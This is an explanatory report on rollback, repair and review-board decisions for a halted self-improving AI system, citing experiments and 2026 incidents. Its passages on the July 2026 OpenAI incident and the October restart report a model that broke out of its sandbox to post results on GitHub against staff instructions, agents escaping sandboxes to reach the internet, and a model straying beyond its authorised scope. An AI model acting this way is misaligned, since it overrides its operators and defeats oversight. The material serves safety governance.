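A developer might prefer to reverse only the harmful change and keep everything else. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 tasks in which a language model modified an agent's harness. The model produced 478 useful changes, but 197 of them (41%) failed a test of whether the system could reliably undo them. A change can destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, if an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new setting doesn't show that the old one was 30. With a wider range of undo commands and up to four attempts, the model found a working reversal for 180 of the 197.

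Saved copies of the affected state did better still, succeeding in all 300 tests in which other changes had touched different parts of the harness, compared with 243 for the model's undo programs. When the other changes had touched the same parts, saved copies succeeded in only 159 tests and the undo programs in 131. The experiment did not cover outside services, and Sah and colleagues note that irreversible actions need compensation instead.

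### An agent whose behaviour outlasted a revert

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) shows what can happen when someone restores only the most visible part of an agent. The agent's written self-description called for care and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, then had the agent handle repeated requests from users who wanted speed and few caveats. The agent decided which of these exchanges to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description but left the memory in place.

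A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to release a software fix after minimal testing. The scores run from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Self-description | Stored memory | Decisive style | Match with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
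| Reverted | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is the share of a change in behaviour that remains after a revert:

H = (drift remaining after the revert) / (drift before the revert)

A ratio of 0 means that behaviour returned fully to its starting point, and 1 means that the revert had no effect. Here H = (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, so about two-thirds of the shift towards decisive answers remained after the revert. An inspector who read only the self-description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

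Tallam calls the experiment preliminary. It used five tasks and one model family, with GPT-4.1 mini answering and GPT-4.1 scoring the answers, and the agent's weights never changed. The ratio also depends on which score is used, as drift measures generally do. The same calculation gives 0.65 for readiness to act and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty.

The experiment also lacks a comparison agent that kept the careful self-description throughout while storing the same requests for speed. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, because its users had asked it to. The result therefore shows that memory can outweigh a restored self-description, but not that the edited self-description had a lasting effect. Either way, a rollback that also cleared the memory would have recreated the control condition, because nothing else about the agent had changed.

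### Finding the last sound version

Suppose the developer has 64 checkpoints and knows that the latest is faulty. If the fault stayed once it appeared, the developer can find where it began in six tests, using the same halving search that dates a change in the system's history. Each test halves the number of checkpoints where the fault could have begun. If it began in checkpoint 41, the developer would test checkpoints 32, 48, 40, 44, 42 and 41, and conclude that 40 was the last sound version.

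A single wrong test result makes this search end at the wrong checkpoint. If each test has an independent 5% chance of error, all six are right with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, so the search fails about one time in four. If a sound checkpoint is wrongly judged faulty, the developer goes back too far and loses some good work. If a faulty checkpoint is wrongly judged sound, the developer may restore the fault.

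Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises the chance of success to about 96%, but requires 18 test runs. That assumes the three runs fail independently, which they would not if the model recognised the test.

The search can also mislead if the fault comes and goes. Suppose it was present in checkpoints 20 to 30 and again from 45 onwards. The search would test 32, 48, 40, 44, 46 and 45, and select 44 without testing any checkpoint from the earlier episode. Checkpoint 44 might behave well and still contain whatever caused the fault both times. Testing all 64 would reveal the pattern, although at the same error rate about three of the results would be wrong.

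Faults in self-improving systems can be intermittent. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one system whose chosen program was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe again after 93. All four programs were different, so the second unsafe version was new.

If the fault began before the first checkpoint, every checkpoint the developer tests will have it, and none will be sound enough to restore. The developer could look for older backups or restore the model from before it could modify itself. But if that model already had the fault, the system must stay halted until someone has repaired it or built a replacement.

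A checkpoint that once passed its tests may no longer be sound. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 72 program histories, selected from each the latest program that had passed the tests then in force, and ran it after the permission rules had changed. Twenty of the 72 programs took unauthorised actions and 15 failed in other ways. Investigators should therefore run current tests on any version they plan to restore.

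### Whether failed versions keep running

The same study examines what the system runs after testing has found a fault. In its experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a small program that carries out protected actions, but the model itself never changes. In the main experiments, the model proposes two new versions of the program in each generation, and a selection rule decides which program runs.

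The programs handle four kinds of permission: access to a session, writing files within a permitted folder, use of a tool, and a simulated user's consent. Each test is a stream of events that mixes requests with changes in circumstances. In one stream, a program receives two requests to publish, the user withdraws consent, and two more requests arrive. A correct program publishes twice and then refuses, but a faulty one publishes four times because it reuses the consent it saved earlier.

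There is an incentive to save permissions because checking them has a high cost. The consent tasks assign a cost of 12 units to asking the user and one unit to acting. In one set of programs told to cut costs, 60 of the 61 changes from safe to unsafe behaviour also lowered the program's cost.

The researchers recorded every action separately from the program's own output, so a program could not hide a violation. They counted a program as safe if it took no unauthorised action, even if it refused everything, and as fully correct only if it also completed all the permitted work.

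In one experiment, programs passed a full set of tests for several rounds, and then the rules changed so that withdrawing one permission could cancel others that depended on it. The system kept an archive of earlier programs with their scores. In 22 of 48 histories, it kept choosing an unsafe program because of a high score from before the change, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When the researchers used current tests to select programs instead, all 48 choices were correct. But six of those 48 programs were still unsafe on combinations of events that the tests had not covered.

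Failures also persisted when the rules stayed the same. Some selection rules keep the current program if it and all the proposed replacements fail. The researchers gave 42 failed programs to each of two editing models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 14 cases, the failed program and both replacements failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while returning to the original restored safety.

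Recovery also depended on which version the models started from. Three weaker models tried to repair the 42 failed programs over six generations. Fourteen programs remained unsafe when the models started from the failed version, compared with one when they started from the original. The stronger models repaired almost all of them either way, so the advantage of starting from the original may shrink as editing models improve.

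A system can roll back and still keep some of the benefits of self-improvement. Under what Zhang and colleagues call validated rollback, the system returns to an earlier program only if that program passes current tests, and pauses if none does. All 288 programs developed under this rule ended up fully correct, and their running costs fell by an average of 43.5%. Editing for efficiency with weaker checks saved 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 programs ended up correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeds them if the system uses each version only briefly.

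Pausing matters most when no earlier version is sound. In 24 histories, the researchers introduced a requirement that every existing program failed, including the original. A correct replacement was available after one generation in 23 histories and after two in the other. Until then, a system that kept running its current program acted unsafely, while one that paused did not.

The programs were small, the researchers assumed that the tests applied the rules correctly, and most experiments included an original program known to be correct. A developer in an emergency may have none of these advantages. Still, the failures came from simple selection rules that the example system's promotion code could easily use too. That code should never restore a version based on an old score, and it should be able to run no version at all.

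Keeping proposed changes separate from the running version makes rollback much easier. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (Shirbint, 2026) describes seven cycles in which a person had to approve each new version. The third failed, so the old version stayed in place and work later resumed from it. The preprint is weak evidence that the approach works in general. It has not been peer reviewed, and its author designed the experiment, ran it and was the only person approving changes. The cycles changed the software around a model, not its weights. The text still includes an instruction not to post it until the supporting data are attached.

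### Repair by further training

A developer could train the faulty model further to remove the fault instead of rolling back. In the example system, returning from day 30 to day 20 would discard 2,880 updates, most of which might be useful. Further training could keep the useful ones, and it is possible even if no sound checkpoint exists.

The best case for repair comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving general ability. The improvement also carried over to a test the agents had not trained for and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But public benchmarks already measured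 these failures, whereas investigators may have to identify the fault from a single incident after an emergency.

A repair can also teach a model to behave well only in the situations that the repair covered. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Harmful answers to standard questions almost disappeared, but the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when the instructions told the model to format its answer like code.

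That rate is low, so the repair helped a lot. But investigators would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a single harmful one, and they would have to know to ask for code. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations from the start. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the code-like format. The example system's training data could contain a similar mixture, so its fault might have been hidden before anyone tried to repair it.

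Rollback is a better first choice than repair when investigators have a version that passes current tests and comes from well before the earliest sign of trouble. It removes any fault introduced after that version, even if nobody knows what triggers the fault. The developer can then recover some of the lost gains by retraining the restored model on data that people have checked. If no sound version exists, repair may be the only alternative to starting again. Investigators should then test the repaired model with cues from the original incident, such as the same tools, file formats and style of instruction, and compare its behaviour with that of the untouched snapshot. Whichever method the developer proposes, the review board should decide whether the resulting system may run.

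## The review board's decision

When the review board meets, it has a frozen system, a partial history of how the system changed, and test results that are evidence against a harmful aim but don't rule it out. The board has five choices.

| Choice | What the board should know first | Whether the board can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Resume | What caused the fault, that the cause has gone, and that new updates won't bring it back | Partly: a second halt cannot recall what the system has already done or passed on |
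| Resume with limits | That the limits would hold even if the system were still faulty | Mostly, as long as the limits hold |
| Roll back | That an earlier version passes current tests and predates the fault | Yes, if the developer keeps the later snapshot, but the restored version's actions remain |
| Keep frozen | That the storage is secure | Yes, at any time, though not the delay |
| Delete | That nobody will need the system again as evidence or for comparison | No |

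The board should demand more evidence for choices that are harder to undo. Keeping the system frozen requires the least evidence, so it is the default when the evidence is incomplete or the members cannot agree. The board can also combine choices. It could return the example system to day 20, run that version with updates switched off, and keep the day-30 snapshot frozen.

Permission to run should expire after a set period, such as two weeks, unless the board renews it, so that the system stops if the board fails to act. The board might also bar the example system from accessing the internet or modifying tools, and limit it to 20 workers instead of 200.

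In July 2026, OpenAI restored limited access within the company to one of its models, which could work on a task for long periods. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. Before restoring access, OpenAI changed its controls to consider whole sequences of actions, since each step may look harmless on its own.

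### Whether to keep the weights

Deleting a dangerous system prevents anyone from stealing or restarting it, but also rules out every other choice. Investigators may have better tools in a year, and if the board has misjudged the cause of the emergency, the snapshot may be the only way to find out.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that models might have preferences that matter morally. The commitment might not cover a research system halted before it was widely used, and a review board is likely to face such a case.

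The risk of keeping a model grows with time. If each of two sealed copies has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is about 18%. The board should therefore set a date for reconsidering the decision. It could also split the decryption key into five parts, held by different organisations, so that any three parts could unlock the snapshot. No single holder could then restart the system. The board could later delete the snapshot by having three of the parts destroyed, which would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including any that had leaked.

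### What a safety case must establish

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to both developing and deploying AI, and notes that they can inform decisions about using AI inside a company. Internal use matters here because a halted research system may never have had an outside user.

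A safety case applies only to its stated use. A case for running the example system without a network connection says nothing about whether it would be safe with one. A case for running it for two weeks with updates off might make four claims:

1. The fault entered at an update on day 23.
2. The restored version, from day 20, does not contain it.
3. Current tests would have revealed any other serious fault.
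4. The system could not reach anything important even if one of the other claims were wrong.

The first three claims form a chain. If each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. The fourth claim is a backup. If it also has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that both the chain and the backup fail is 0.27 × 0.10, or about 3%. A board should therefore find out which claims depend on one another, because adding a claim to a chain doesn't make the case stronger.

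Before any restart, Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical team to present a safety case that includes an emergency plan for risks that appear afterwards. She takes both requirements from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which expects reactor designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and requires emergency plans before it licenses a plant.

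She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A board that applied her standard strictly might keep a capable system frozen for years. That delay is easier to accept in the government project she imagines, which has no domestic competitors, than in a company that has them.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's board

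In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, Congress would give a civilian-led board legal power to approve or forbid important steps, such as training a larger model or using a new one for research. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. Its authority would cover technical safety but not how the government used AI against its rivals. She admits the two are hard to separate, because fear of an adversary can make people accept more risk.

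Technical experts would be full members of the board with binding votes. She contrasts this with the Interim Committee, which advised the US president on nuclear energy in 1945. Four physicists advised that committee without being members, and many other scientists disagreed with their view on using the bomb against Japan.

Her preferred model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, they must be respected experts in nuclear safety.

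Expertise is harder to define in AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She would therefore choose members for their knowledge of those risks instead of their general research record, and suggests recruiting from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. The survey also found that people who knew the concepts tended to see more risk, so this method would probably produce a cautious board. She also suggests adding people who test defence technology, who might bring a different outlook.

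A simple majority would be enough for lower-risk, reversible decisions, such as adopting a new evaluation method. Decisions that might be irreversible would need a supermajority, and she includes resuming training after a pause among them. By the same logic, deleting the system should need a supermajority too. If neither resuming training nor deletion won enough votes, the system would stay frozen.

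A supermajority rule prevents some errors and causes others. Suppose each of five members judges a system correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Votes needed to resume | Chance of resuming an unsafe system | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |

A stricter voting rule for resuming the system makes sense if resuming an unsafe system would do far more harm than delaying a safe one. But board members who all read the same misleading report will tend to make the same mistake, which no voting rule can correct.

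Two other parts of her design would give the board a second source of information. A risk monitoring team, separate from the staff responsible for reducing the risks, would estimate the probability of each serious outcome. Employees who disagreed with a safety judgement could take their case to a three-person panel, as employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. They could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them, and they could appeal the panel's decision.

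### Who decides at present

Today the companies decide for themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, describes these arrangements:

- OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and to a committee of its board.
- Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.
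- Google DeepMind has internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, that review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

These bodies know the systems well and can meet quickly, but they are part of, or closely tied to, the company whose product they are judging. None has a public legal mandate to refuse a restart.

Public regulators vary in how much they can compel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners make binding decisions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right to enter facilities, and the Department of Energy must answer its recommendations but may reject them. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether the aircraft may fly.

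That division would suit a halted AI system. Investigators who have no vote on the restart have less reason to adjust their findings to support a restart. They should give the board a report that separates observations from interpretations, ranks the possible explanations, states how confident they are in each, and lists missing evidence and unresolved disagreements. They have to start within hours, because the developer has the best access to the evidence early on and loses money every week the restart is delayed.

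There is a case for giving the final vote to public officials instead of technical experts. A restart can affect jobs, national security and civil liberties, and AI experts have no special authority to decide which harms society should accept. But officials may not be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. A reasonable compromise would require both groups to approve a restart, so that experts could block an unsafe one and officials could refuse one because of its wider effects.

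Either group will depend on AI-written analysis, because no board can read a million log entries. Conitzer warns that people may stop understanding a self-improvement process but let it continue because an AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, a board will find it even harder to challenge a far more capable one.

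Board members could resist this by writing down their own view of the main evidence before they read the AI's conclusion. A person should also check each claim that could change the vote against the original record, and a different model should argue for the opposite decision. These checks help only while people can still follow the evidence.

### When to stop reviewing

A longer review may find a hidden fault, but it also delays useful work. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a fault remains, that restarting with it would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that each week of delay causes a loss of 5 units. The review finds half of any remaining faults each week, and finding one prevents the whole loss.

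The first week of review has a 1% chance of finding a fault, so its expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Among 10,000 such systems, 200 would be faulty. The first week would find 100 of them, leaving 100 faulty systems among the remaining 9,900, or about 1.01%. A second week would have half that chance of finding a fault in one of these systems, so its expected benefit is about 0.00505 × 1,000 = 5.05.

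| Week | Chance of a fault at the start | Expected benefit of the week | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.01% | 5.05 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.51% | 2.5 | 5 |

The board should stop after two weeks. In general, another week is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the current chance of a fault, d the share of faults that a week of review finds, L the loss and c the weekly cost of delay. Here the chance of a fault must be above 1%. The second week barely passes, so a slightly higher cost of delay would end the review after one.

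A larger loss justifies a longer review, but the length of the review grows much more slowly than the loss. If the loss is 10,000, the review should last five weeks, and if it is a million, 11 weeks. Each week in which the review finds no fault roughly halves the remaining chance that there is one, so even a very large loss justifies only a few more weeks.

If the loss is unbounded, any chance of a fault, however small, would justify another week of review under this rule, and the system would never restart. The board would then have to choose a probability of disaster it is willing to accept, as nuclear regulators do, or reduce the possible loss by placing limits on the system. If those limits cut the possible loss from 1,000 units to 100, the first week of review is worth only 1 unit, and restarting at once with the limits is better than waiting.

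The review may also find very little. If it catches only 5% of faults each week, the first week reduces the expected loss by 1 but gives up 5 units of useful work, so under the rule the board should skip the review. Restarting the system would still carry an expected loss of 20, so it is worthwhile only if the system would then do more than four weeks of useful work, at 5 units a week. Otherwise, the board should roll it back or keep it frozen.

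Halving the risk every week is an optimistic assumption, since reviewers usually find the easy faults first. Suppose that half of the original 2% risk comes from faults that the tests cannot detect, perhaps because the system can tell when it is being tested. No number of clean weeks would then bring the chance of a fault below about 1%. A board should therefore ask for evidence that investigators can still find faults in the later weeks of a review, such as planted faults that they discovered only in those weeks.

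### The restarts of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest reinforcement learning run until smaller runs and evaluations had tested its safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI has published its reasons for restarting, but its account of the decision does not name any person or body that authorised it.

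The same account includes an encouraging test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks in an environment with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the run OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, and this result may not hold for them. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

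OpenAI restarted work in stages. It moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first, and other work stayed paused until it met the new standard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the limits added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

The October restart depended on repairing the weaknesses that OpenAI's security tests had exposed. In those tests, AI agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. But OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune. That wording does not rule out a harder route, which a capable system might find.

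Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce it until 23 October, as Reuters reported. For those three weeks, outsiders had no chance to question the decision.

OpenAI has proposed that developers produce safety cases before continuing frontier reinforcement learning. This would put the argument for a restart in writing, but it would be much more useful if someone outside the company could reject the case. If the people who want the run to continue also judge the safety case, they may write down their reasons without testing them.

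### When a rival may go ahead

Some might argue to the board that keeping a system frozen is pointless because a rival will start self-improvement anyway. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in August of an urgent need to prepare for similar development outside the company. Conitzer uses game theory to analyse this kind of argument.

In his model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, but each process does expected damage r to both players. The damage from two processes might add up to 2r, or one process might do all the possible damage, so that a second adds nothing. The table gives one player's payoff in each case.

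| The player's choice | If the rival starts | If the rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Start, and damage adds up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Start, and damage does not add up | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Refrain | −r | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes the player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. Conitzer works through three levels of risk:

- If r is 1/4, both players start, and each ends up with 1/2. They are better off than if both had refrained.
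- If r is 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2. Both would have preferred the 0 they could have had by refraining. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.
- If r is 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, so both refrain.

The argument about the rival works only when damage is not cumulative. If r is 3/2 and the rival has started, a player does better by starting (−1/2) than by refraining (−3/2). But if the rival refrains, the player does better by refraining. Both starting and both refraining are stable outcomes, and both players prefer that neither starts.

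Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well too, because if the house is that flammable, it will burn down anyway. But neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. He suggests that they could drift into the bad outcome through habit, after years of using small and fairly safe candles, and that AI companies may be doing something similar.

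He thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes, and the model extends easily to that case. Suppose a second process adds a share s of the damage done by the first. If the rival has already started, joining in is worthwhile only when s × r is less than 1. When r is 3/2, this means the second process must add less than two-thirds as much damage as the first. A board told that a rival will go ahead anyway should therefore ask how much extra danger its own system would add.

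In the model, both players' systems are equally dangerous, but a board reviewing a halted system knows that its own system has already gone wrong. Unless the rival has had a similar failure, the board has reason to think its own system is the riskier of the two. The players in the model also know r, but Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate it, and wants more clarity before anyone starts.

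### What governments must be told and what they can order

Developers may have to report an incident long before a board decides what to do about it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting rules.

| Rules | Status | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
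| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the EU's five-day category better than California's 24-hour one, because it posed no obvious threat to life. Under the EU code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers more willing to report before they know the cause.

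Governments have more power to demand information from developers than to order them to act. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those powers are designed for models on the European market, so they may not cover a research system that nobody outside the company has used. California and New York rely on transparency requirements and fines. The fines can reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither state's law sets up a procedure for ordering a developer to halt a system or keep it frozen.

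Company policies leave a similar gap. OpenAI's governance framework, which explains how it meets California and EU rules, covers models the company has released and sometimes internal use, but only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A self-modifying system that escaped its controls would probably be covered, but one that quietly weakened its own tests might not be. According to OpenAI (2026), its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current law, but a company can change those when it likes.

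In September 2026, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

### Emergency proposals from RAND and for China

Few governments have said what they would do once a developer reported an uncontrolled system. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of such incidents and criteria for detecting them. Developers would then write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Governments would consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

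China already has a general emergency system that could cover AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and in 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines applying the same four phases to generative AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues point out that existing Chinese rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. They propose that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. They cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as a reason to make such policies binding.

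Both sets of proposals recommend early warning, reporting and fast containment. The RAND study puts more emphasis on getting developers and governments to agree on basic terms. The proposals for China are based on a government with an established chain of command, and concentrate on what developers should do before an emergency. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

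They also propose that, after containment, investigators look for the causes without assigning blame, so that staff will speak honestly, and that developers revise their policies and rehearse past incidents. A decision to restart the system would belong in this phase, but the listed measures are for learning from an incident and don't cover who may make that decision.

China has shown that a government can restrict an AI agent quickly. After OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour and to shut down, handle, trace and correct any risk they found. These instructions come close to the four-step response, but they leave out preserving the agent's state before correcting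 the problem.
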